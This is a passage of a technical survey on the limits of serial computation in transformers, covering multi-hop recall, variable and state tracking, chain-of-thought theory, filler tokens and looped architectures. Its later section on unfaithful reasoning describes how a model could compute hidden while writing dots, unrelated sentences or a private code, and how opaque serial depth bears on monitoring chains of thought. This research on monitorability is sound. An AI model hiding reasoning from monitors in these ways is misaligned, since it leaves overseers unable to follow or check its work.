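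By September 2026, the limit had moved. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new questions. One starts from Albert Einstein's birthplace and goes to the longest river there, the national capital farthest down that river, the inventor after whom its airport is named, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. Subramani then gave away the early steps one at a time:

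| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

The system reported no reasoning tokens for either model. Subramani informally estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. Each percentage comes from asking a single question 20 or 50 times. Subramani picked these examples from the 24 partly because Sol was bad at them, so they exaggerate the gap, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24.

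*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) includes a much larger test of 1,000 lookup questions with up to ten hops. Astra got all of them right, while GPT-5.5 got 63%. This doesn't show that Astra can recall ten facts in sequence, because four rounds of doubling are enough to follow a chain of ten links if the chain is in the prompt. Astra also scored only 31% on Sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle, without written reasoning.

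It is not clear why Astra is so much better at recall. Raschka reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist has said its current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. GPT-4 answered fewer than 10% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, so extra depth alone seems unlikely to explain how Astra chains four or five hops. News reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, say that Astra passes its vectors through the same layers more than once. That would let it use a fact stored in the lower layers for a later hop, as models did when Biran and colleagues patched vectors back to earlier layers and when Zhang and colleagues shared weights between layers. Subramani finds this explanation plausible, but better training could also have stored more facts in the upper layers.

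## Tracking variables and objects through long text and code

Facts in a program or a story change as the text goes on, so a model that finds a fact may still be wrong if a later line has replaced it. For example, a reader of a mystery novel needs to know who has the knife just before the murder. This example comes from *StateBench* (2026), in which the nonprofit research institute Ai2 announced a benchmark that tests how well language models follow such changes through long documents.

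### Four kinds of assignment

The paper behind the benchmark, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sorts state-tracking problems into four levels. Each level corresponds to something a programmer can do to a variable, and includes the levels above it in this table.

| Level (formal name) | Code | How to find the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | Find the assignment |
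| Reassigned (aperiodic) | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find the latest assignment |
| Self-updated (soluble) | `x = x + 3` | Find the latest plain assignment and add the updates since then |
| Swapped (general finite) | `x, y = y, x` | Find what y held just before, which may depend on earlier swaps |

The levels are based on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that a cascade of simple components can reproduce any system with a finite number of states. Tracking variables that are assigned once requires only a switch that never switches back. Reassignment requires flip-flops, memory cells that hold a value until something overwrites it. Self-updates also require counters that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Swaps can require components that no combination of counters and memory cells can replace, such as the even permutations of five objects, so this level includes the S5 word problem.

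### How far up a transformer can get

The levels that a transformer can express depend largely on how precisely it stores numbers:

- With a fixed number of bits per number, as in deployed models, an ordinary transformer can express the assigned-once level and no more. Some ways of rounding let it solve a few reassignment problems too.
- If the averaging inside attention is more precise than the rest of the model, it can express some reassignment problems but not all.
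- With about $\log n$ bits throughout, an idealised transformer can express everything up to and including self-updates. Each of its heads divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions. Whether ordinary attention can do the same is an open question.
- No fixed-depth transformer with $\log n$ bits can express the whole swap level unless TC0 = NC1.

Self-updates look sequential, but the order of the additions doesn't matter. Suppose that the value of x wraps round at a prime number $p$. For each possible increase $r$, one head counts how many times it occurs, which gives $c_r$. Later layers then compute the total:

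$$S = \Big(\sum_{r=1}^{p-1} r\,(c_r \bmod p)\Big) \bmod p$$

If $p$ is 7 and the program adds 3 four times and 5 twice, the total is 12 + 10 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Eight layers are enough for any number of updates.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal left open whether a fixed-depth transformer can solve A4 × Z5. With this construction, an idealised one can, because A4 × Z5 breaks down into four counters. Each counter needs eight layers, for a total of 32, so the smaller models in their experiments may still have had too few layers.

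The case where only attention has extra precision corresponds to C-RASP, the theory that best matched Altabaa and colleagues' results. If C-RASP can express a set of components, it can also express any cascade of them. Cascades of flip-flops can solve every reassignment problem, but C-RASP can't, so it can't express a flip-flop, which recalls the last value written. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will have trouble with even this simple task on long inputs.

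### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, had already found this problem in practice. Their task has three instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and after "read" the model must give the last bit stored. After write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, the correct response to "read" is 1.

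Carry-lookahead in addition involves the same task. Columns that generate or stop a carry act as writes, and columns that pass one on act as ignores. A model that retrieves the wrong carry bit gets a digit wrong.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The models appeared to learn the task perfectly, but they made scattered errors when tested on sparser strings, with 98% "ignore" instructions, and on denser ones, with 10%. The error rate varied between training runs and within a single run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

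Two layers are enough to express the task, so the errors don't come from a lack of depth. One cause is that attention gets diluted. If the correct position scores higher than each of $n$ others by a margin $m$, its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + n}.$$

When $e^m$ is 1,000, the correct position gets 91% of the attention with 100 competing positions but only 9% with 10,000. This drop is closely related to the weakness Hahn identified in transformers computing parity.

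Dilution doesn't explain the errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually only a couple of instructions back. Liu and colleagues proved that in a simplified one-layer model, even a head that attends to a single position can pick the wrong one unless its weights satisfy an exact condition. Its attention scores must favor both writes and recent positions, in the right balance. If recency has too much weight, a recent "ignore" can score higher than an older write, and if it has too little, the last two writes get nearly equal attention. This could be why both kinds of string caused errors.

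Training methods that sharpen attention cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but nothing the researchers tried eliminated them. Ordinary language models with around 10 billion parameters also made rare errors, which became more likely as the text got longer. The researchers propose that such errors cause some cases where a model contradicts a document it has just read, though their experiments don't test this directly.

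### Rereading the text instead of keeping a state

A recurrent network updates a state at every step, whereas a transformer keeps the whole text available and often selects the relevant parts only when it needs them. Mozer and colleagues argue that this kind of lookup is no substitute for maintaining a changing state.

One example is a game in which the model picks a number from 1 to 100 and answers guesses with "higher" or "lower". Gemini 3, in its fast mode, answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers. In its thinking mode, it picked 42 in its written reasoning and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42.

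These failures are weak evidence for the argument about depth. A model can play the game consistently without choosing a number. It only has to find the lowest guess that got the answer "lower" and the highest that got "higher", then give an answer that leaves a number between them. Finding a lowest and a highest value doesn't involve a chain of steps. In the second game, the number was already in the text, but the model failed to use it.

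Swaps are a better test of the argument. Take this program:

1. `a = 5; b = 9; c = 2`
2. `a, b = b, a`
3. `b, c = c, b`
4. `a = 7`
5. `a, c = c, a`

You can find the final value of a by working backwards. Line 5 sets a to the value of c, line 3 sets c to the value of b, and line 2 sets b to the original value of a, so the answer is 5. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, as in a multi-hop question. A model that looked for the last literal number assigned to a would answer 7.

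Rereading is enough to track a variable when a model can identify the relevant lines without first working out an intermediate state. It can do this when variables are assigned once, reassigned, or updated from their own values, although such updates also require counting. When variables are swapped, which lines are relevant depends on where earlier swaps left the value. The model can still shorten the chain by combining neighbouring swaps, as in the shell game.

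### What models do with objects in boxes

In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published a test in which a model reads the contents of several boxes, then a series of changes, and then names what is in one box. For example, Box 1 might start with a peach, then gain a watch and an apple moved from Box 0. Pretrained models of the time could follow several changes, but only to a limited extent. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared models with versions of the same models trained further on code, and found that the additional training improved tracking.

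In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models this task with seven boxes and trained simple classifiers on a model's internal vector at the last word before its answer. One set of classifiers predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

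The model therefore seems to gather the facts about one box when the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of all seven. It doesn't replay the changes from layer to layer, since the box's earlier contents didn't become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Simple classifiers can miss information stored in a complicated form, but Tang and colleagues also failed to find updated contents at the phrases that describe each change.

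When the text describes an object being put in a box, attention heads pass along the object's position in the text, and later heads go to that position and copy the name. When an object is removed, the model instead attaches a tag to it that makes the model less likely to output the object's name. The tag isn't tied to one box, so if a jar is removed from Box 2 and later put in Box 5, the tag could stop the model from naming the jar in Box 5. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict new kinds of error and then found them in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

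Li and colleagues found that models trained on permutations do combine updates through successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the box texts name the object that each change affects. Once a sentence places the apple in Box 1, its earlier locations don't matter, so finding the apple is a reassignment problem. But many ordinary sentences don't name the object. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which pairs of people exchange whatever they are holding, and a model must work out who has which item. The latest sentence about a person isn't enough to determine this, because it doesn't name the item.

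### Up to 64,000 changes

StateBench compares the four levels on problems that are otherwise nearly identical. Each problem starts as a list of swaps and plain assignments among 2 to 16 variables. The researchers then rewrite it for the other levels. If a is 3, b is 7 and values wrap round at 10, they can replace a swap of a and b in three ways:

- As self-updates, it becomes `a = a + 4` and `b = b + 6`.
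- As reassignments, it becomes `a = 7` and `b = 3`.
- At the assigned-once level, it becomes `a = 3` and `b = 7`, so every assignment repeats the variable's starting value.

All versions use the same variables and put the assignments in the same positions. They range from 8 to 64,000 assignments and come in six formats, including code, spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms.

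The researchers trained transformers with 275 million parameters from scratch on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. They also tested existing models without further training, including two open models with 7 billion parameters and four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna).

| Level | Transformers trained on the task | Open 7B models | Frontier models |
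|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned once | Accurate at training lengths, worse on longer inputs | High | High |
| Reassigned | Accurate at training lengths, worse on longer inputs | About 90%, lower beyond 8,000 tokens | High |
| Self-updated | Worse beyond training lengths | Unreliable | Near zero somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| Swapped | Errors even at training lengths | Chance at every length | Near zero somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

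The transformers trained from scratch eventually failed even at the assigned-once level, which a single layer can express. The input length they could handle depended on how they represented position. Without a position encoding, accuracy fell as soon as the inputs were longer than those in training. With a common encoding called RoPE, accuracy held until the inputs were about ten times the training length. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, did not have this problem on the first three levels and could partly handle longer swap problems. As with parity and permutations, the theory correctly identified swaps as the hardest case, but the transformers also failed at easier levels for reasons other than expressibility.

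The open models chose among five possible final states, so random guessing would score 20%. Each model's reported score is its best across six formats, which makes the results generous. Some small models were almost perfect on problems that assigned each variable only once when the problems looked like a familiar long-context test, but close to guessing when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions. Wording alone can therefore make a model fail, even on a problem that needs only one lookup.

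### Could the frontier models reason or run code?

The frontier models had to generate the final state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes them as reasoning models, but doesn't report whether reasoning was on, how many tokens they could use for it, or whether they could run code. How to interpret their failure depends on these details.

If the models had to answer immediately, their scores show how much they can work out from rereading alone. At roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, 10,000 to 64,000 tokens is about 400 to 4,000 assignments. A large model probably has enough layers to combine that many updates in pairs, but hasn't learned a method that works at this length.

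If the models could reason before answering, they could have written down the state after each assignment. Near-zero scores would then suggest that they ran out of tokens, skipped steps, or made a mistake in a very long list. A model with a code tool could turn the instructions into a program and run it, but it would have to copy thousands of lines correctly unless the tool could read the original file.

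In any of these cases, length alone can't explain the drop between levels, because the same models did well on reassignment in texts with the same variables and number of assignments. The drop on self-updates is harder to interpret because that version also requires arithmetic.

### How often real code needs the hard levels

The StateBench paper examines CruxEval, a set of Python functions with known inputs and outputs, to see whether ordinary programs resemble the benchmark's hard levels. It unrolls any loops, then measures the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. This is a form of sensitivity, the property that makes parity hard to learn. In StateBench, the median share is 0.08 for assigned-once and reassigned variables, 0.76 for self-updates and 0.75 for swaps. The CruxEval functions form two main clusters, one with very low shares and one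 with very high shares, with others spread between them.

The researchers plausibly conclude that understanding real code requires more than reassignment, but their measure can't separate self-updates from swaps, whose medians are nearly equal. A function that adds up a list is highly sensitive because changing any subtotal changes the result, even though the additions can happen in any order. The evidence therefore doesn't show how many real programs reach the level that, according to circuit theory, transformers can't handle. It also covers only code, and the researchers leave open how often the hard levels occur in other text.

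Real text may also be easier than StateBench because it often restates current values. A program prints a variable, or a report gives the current balance, and a model can track changes from that point. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested this effect by training a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on records of Python sessions. Each record contained 64 commands that permuted five variables, with the current values revealed occasionally. As the reveals became less frequent, the model rapidly lost the ability to track the permutations.

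## Writing the steps out: what chain of thought adds and what it does not

When a text rarely restates the current values, a model can write them down itself in a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that it writes as tokens and reads back before it answers.

### One line per permutation

Take the word problem for five objects again, with the list 42315, 12534, 23451, 42315, 31524. Each digit gives the place an object moves to. Starting from A B C D E, a model can write the order after each permutation:

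1. 42315 gives D B C A E.
2. 12534 gives D B A E C.
3. 23451 gives C D B A E.
4. 42315 gives A D B C E.
5. 31524 gives D C A E B.

For every line, the model only has to find the next permutation on the list, find the order on the line above and combine the two, so line 5,000 would need no more layers than line 5. Once the model has written a line, it reads that line at the bottom layer on the next forward pass and can use all its layers again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can therefore chain up to about $L \times T$ layers of computation, or 40,000 with 40 layers and 1,000 tokens.

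Writing the steps out takes time because a model can process all the tokens of its input at once but has to generate its own tokens one after another.

### What a given number of steps adds

Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that written steps let a transformer solve an arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve without them. More general theorems followed, which relate the number of steps to the input length $n$:

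| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every regular language, including the S5 word problem |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few steps add so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. If each step is a 0 or a 1, twenty steps allow about a million chains. The circuit checks all of them in parallel, testing whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. There are $n$ chains with $\log_2 n$ steps, so the circuit stays a reasonable size. With 1,000 steps there would be about $10^{301}$ chains, too many to check this way.

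Li, Liu and colleagues used this argument to prove the bound in the first row for models with about $\log n$ bits per number. If the number of bits is fixed, as in deployed models, a transformer that takes $\log n$ steps can still compute only functions in AC0. Parity is outside AC0, so such a model needs more than $\log n$ steps to compute parity at every length. This result does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

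A regular language corresponds to a yes-or-no question about a string that a machine with a fixed number of states can answer in one pass. One example is whether a list of permutations returns every object to its starting position. Writing down the machine's state after each symbol is enough to answer any such question.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved the stronger result that $T$ written steps can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates. The model writes the output of one gate at each step, so the circuit can be any depth. The position encoding specifies the type of the next gate and which two earlier values it takes as inputs. The circuit for each input length is therefore built into the network in advance, and a new length requires a new network.

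Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoided this by having a single set of weights simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token carries out one step of the machine, which gives the result in the last row of the table. Their construction also relies on idealised assumptions, namely that attention heads divide their attention equally among the best-matching positions and can't attend to their own position, and that layer normalization can act on a chosen part of a vector.

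Some tasks need more steps than they have input symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for an input of $n$ symbols, a Turing machine can reproduce $n$ written steps in roughly $n^2$ time. So $n$ steps can't be enough to parse every kind of nested phrase structure unless someone finds a parsing algorithm that runs about that fast, and the best known ones are slower. About $n^2$ steps are enough to decide whether a directed graph contains a path between two points, but that would be 100 million tokens for a description of 10,000 symbols. A task that can be solved with written steps can therefore still be impractical.

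Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, under standard conjectures, the number of chain-of-thought steps must grow faster than $\log n$ for graph connectivity and for some regular languages. But about $\log n$ layers are enough for the same tasks.

### Measuring the difference

Written steps could help simply because they give a model more to learn from. To test this, Li, Liu and colleagues trained three groups of shallow transformers. The first were trained on only the final answer. The second also had the running result as a training label at each position, but couldn't use those labels as input. The third wrote the running results as tokens.

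On S5, only the third group did well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five places. Written steps also helped greatly with repeated squaring and evaluating Boolean circuits. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, the labels alone were enough for shallow models at moderate lengths.

The extra labels therefore don't explain the gain on S5. But S5 doesn't always require written steps, because Liu, Ash and colleagues used similar labels to train models with up to 16 layers to compose 100 permutations. The gain on S5 shows what written steps do for a model with few layers.

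Results on ordinary benchmarks are similar. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on up to 800 questions from each of five benchmarks. Each model had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write up to 2,048 tokens in the other. The table gives the percentage correct without and with written steps.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
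|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

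Kurtulush also found that direct answers got steadily worse as problems required more steps, while answers with written steps hardly changed. Sprague and colleagues had earlier found that 95% of the gain from writing out steps on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

The large gains on mathematics fit the idea that written steps help with serial dependencies, but circuit theory doesn't predict them. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and these models have 28 to 64 layers. Kurtulush points out that the depth theorem that motivated the study guarantees failure only for prompts longer than about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. More likely, as with multi-hop recall, the models have enough layers but haven't learned to chain the steps within them.

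The evidence that steps are useless elsewhere is weaker. The models may have seen many of the ARC questions in training, in which case they had little to work out. Kurtulush's sorting of benchmarks by difficulty class is also rough, and a language model that classified the individual questions agreed with it only weakly.

Written steps clearly lowered scores in only one case, when the smallest model wrote Python functions. That result is hard to interpret because the 7B model beat the 32B model by 12 points without written steps, which suggests that the scores depend partly on how each model lays out its code.

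### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether the extra tokens have to contain anything by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots. The dots don't depend on what the model computes, so the model can process them together with the question as one longer input. Like the filler in Greenblatt's tests, they add positions but no layers. A transformer with any polynomial number of dots therefore remains in TC0.

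Extra positions can still be useful for a task that involves many separate checks. In the 3SUM task, the input is a list of numbers such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit, ignoring carries. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10, which leaves 0 when the carry is dropped. The model can use a separate dot for each pair of numbers. One layer adds the pairs, the next searches for a third number that completes each sum, and the last position checks whether any search succeeded.

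Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model on this task with and without dots. On lists of 12 numbers, the model with dots got 100% right. The model without dots got 66%, close to guessing, despite training five times as long. On lists of six, the model could learn the task either way. In a second task, the model had to decode disguised input before matching pairs. It scored 93.6% with dots, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

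Learning to use the dots was hard. A model trained only on examples with dots did no better than one without them. The successful models were also trained on examples that included the sum of every pair, which can be computed in parallel. When the choice of what to check next in the written examples instead depended on earlier results, the skill did not transfer to dots in eight of nine runs.

That may be why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on standard benchmarks, though newer models did gain from it in Greenblatt's tests.

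### One long chain or many short ones

A user with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long chain of thought, or on many short ones whose answers are put to a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a task where a graph has two separate pieces and the model must say which of two targets is in the same piece as a starting point.

One chain of polynomial length can solve this by exploring the graph step by step. If each chain instead has a fixed length, however large the graph, then a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains does no better than chance on large graphs, assuming a standard conjecture holds. In the proof, each short chain is within TC0, and the vote acts as one more threshold gate that adds only a little depth.

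To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that each written step reveals only the neighbours of one point. If the two pieces are paths 20 links long, 19 steps always give the right answer. With nine steps or fewer, the model can't connect the starting point to a target and is right exactly half the time. Taking a vote among a thousand such short chains is also right only half the time.

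Voting can fail even when each chain is longer than the shortest route. In a second kind of graph, two paths connect each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. A model that picks at random will take the longer path about half the time. Over many junctions, its route will almost always be close to 1.5 times the length of the shortest, so a chain limited to slightly less than that is very unlikely to reach the end. The number of chains needed for a reliable vote then grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

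In experiments, both a small transformer trained on the task and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, followed this pattern over part of the range tested, where making each chain slightly shorter meant that many more chains were needed to compensate. When the researchers trained a model on the task with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, its chains gradually grew longer.

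The exact step counts don't apply to real models, because a transformer with several layers can follow more than one link per token. The graphs were also designed to be hard for voting, which works better when each short chain has a fair chance of reaching the answer.

### Learning to write longer chains than in training

The theorems above establish that suitable weights exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked when a model trained on short chains will also write long ones correctly. They used the counting-based theory C-RASP as the criterion for which methods carry over to longer inputs. They proved that if the model writes with a fixed set of symbols and its chain of thought follows a method that meets this criterion, the problem it solves is in TC0. In this setting, requiring length generalization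 removes the advantage that written steps have in the expressivity theorems.

The five permutations from earlier show one reason. The list contains 42315 twice, followed by 12534 the first time and 31524 the second. A model that finds its place by looking for the permutation it has just used can't tell which of those two comes next. It could use position instead, but exact lookups by position tend to fail at lengths the model has never seen. Models can also struggle to find the latest value of something that has changed several times, as in the flip-flop task.

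Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each:

- Every item in the input gets its own label, called a signpost, which the model repeats whenever it refers to the item. With signposts, the two copies of 42315 are no longer the same.
- The model writes down changes, not values. Suppose a bit starts at 0 and the log reads 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. It has changed to 1 twice and back once, so it must now be 1. The model only has to count the entries and doesn't need to know which is the latest.

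Kraus and colleagues proved that an idealised learner with an unlimited supply of signposts can reproduce any Turing machine and generalise to longer inputs. The number of tokens grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. Real models have a limited vocabulary, but their input length is also limited, so a large enough set of signposts could cover every input they can take.

They then trained six-layer transformers on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, an ordinary written chain failed on the longer strings, but a chain that the model could produce by counting worked up to twice the training length. For 1101, this second chain is "even, odd, even, odd", which has one more word than the string has ones and ends with the answer. On S5, signposts alone kept the model accurate up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the log of changes helped further.

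Signposts, given as number labels in the prompt, also generally improved the results of three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When the same models had to give the final values of variables in a program without reasoning, comments such as "1 -> 0" beside each assignment made them much more accurate.

The theorem assumes an idealised learner that always picks a simple method consistent with its training data, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Still, Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same weakness in trained transformers, which had to learn written sums almost separately for each length. Parity is the clearest example. It is in TC0, yet an ordinary written chain still didn't generalise, so the format of the steps can matter as much as having them.

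### When the text is not the computation

A chain of thought may not record how the model reached its answer. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but its internal pathways had done something else. A model can also write misleading steps before it answers. Pfau and colleagues point out that if a model can compute while writing a row of dots, it can also do so while writing sentences about something else.

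One reply is that this matters less for tasks that a model can't do without the steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) made this argument precise in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's finished chain with dots or a copy of the question, the model answers after one forward pass over text that contains none of its earlier work. This procedure is a fixed-depth circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. For long lists of elements of A5, the group of even permutations of five objects, the ceiling is chance accuracy, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ.

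As predicted, small transformers trained with written steps solved A5 problems at every length tested, from 8 to 128 permutations, and fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters scored 52 to 82 percentage points lower on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, when their steps were erased. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not lower scores, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered them as much as erasing the tokens did.

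The mathematics results are weaker evidence than the A5 results, because nobody knows the ceiling for the mathematics problems. A finished chain also usually states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer along with the reasoning. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. This would also explain why the order of the sentences made no difference.

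Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the text carries information the model needs. The text could still be misleading or unreadable. For example, a model could write the order of the five objects in a private code, and the theorem would still hold.

Written steps may also become necessary only when the number of permutations is very high. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols in one forward pass, and 80 layers on strings of up to 440,000. Trained models fall far short of this, but at these lengths they need written steps because of their training, which could change. Training can also teach a model to do several steps in a single pass that it used to write out.

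*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model could compute without writing it out. The measure is the length of the longest series of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. The upper bounds are 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. Most of these operations are parts of long sums within a layer, so the bounds do not represent thousands of reasoning steps.

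Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated a similar figure for open models and found that it has grown slowly in recent years. Their measure treats ordinary written text as readable because the model first learned to write by imitating people. The measure still counts the text as readable if later training garbles it, so a low figure limits the length of a hidden chain but doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the visible one.

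Hidden depth can be much greater when a model passes on something other than ordinary text. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a draft of its text over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the upper bound on its hidden depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't.

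GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of OpenAI's earlier models, and it is unclear why. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra might be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, which could be part of the cause.

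## Changing the architecture: more depth, loops and recurrence

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more serial computation without changing its design. The alternative is to change the design so that the model can take more steps before it writes anything. The main obstacle is slow training, because a network that must finish one token before it starts the next leaves most of a parallel chip idle.

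No design can fully avoid this trade-off between parallelism and serial computation. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an architecture able to solve every polynomial-time problem in one pass could not process long texts in parallel, unless a widely held conjecture is false. It also argues that transformers give up more serial computation than they have to. A problem in NC1, such as the five-cup game, takes only about 20 rounds for a million tokens, which would be practical for a model.

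### Repeating a block of layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, so its depth can grow with the input while its weights stay the same. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for an input of length $n$, about $\log_2 n$ repeats are enough to solve two kinds of problem. If the usual conjectures hold, a fixed-depth transformer can't solve either kind in general.

One is recognising any regular language, which includes solving the S5 word problem. Their model repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, then runs nine final layers. Each repeat merges neighbouring stretches of the input, as in the shell game.

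The other is deciding whether a graph contains a path between two points. The model starts by recording which points have a direct link. On each repeat, it marks points $i$ and $j$ as connected if it has already connected both of them to some point $k$:

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \exists k \; \big( B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j) \big)$$

Each repeat doubles the maximum length of the paths the model can find, from two links after one repeat to 1,024 after ten. For a graph of $n$ points, the model needs $n^3$ blank tokens after the input to check every combination of three points at once, which is a million tokens for 100 points.

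A fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 as long as its width grows only polynomially, so widening the model can't substitute for adding depth. Writing $\log n$ tokens also leaves it in TC0, because a circuit can try every chain that short. But repeating the block passes on a whole vector at every position, and there are far too many possible combinations of those vectors for a circuit to try.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested depth against width by training ordinary, unlooped transformers on A5, with the running result as a label at every position. For each size of model, they found the longest sequence on which the best run was at least 95% accurate. Two formulas fitted the results well, where $d$ is the number of layers, $w$ the width and $n$ the length:

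$$d \approx 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n \approx 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$$

The depth formula comes from models with 6 to 24 layers and a width of 512. It implies that six layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. The width formula comes from six-layer models. Taken literally, it implies that a six-layer model would need a width of hundreds of trillions to handle 310 permutations.

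Their proof needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers if each layer can have its own weights, so 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 64 symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal's figure of 107 for a 32-layer model, quoted earlier, leaves out the rounding.

Unless another standard conjecture is false, logarithmic looping can't evaluate arbitrary circuits or solve the other problems that Liu and colleagues call inherently serial, like predicting Rule 110. Those problems need a number of repeats that grows much faster.

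### Recurrence that can run in parallel

An LSTM update passes the recurrent state through a nonlinear function, and there is no compact way to merge two such updates without knowing the starting state. If each update only multiplies the state by a matrix, two updates can be merged by multiplying their matrices, since applying $A_1$ and then $A_2$ is the same as applying $A_2A_1$ once.

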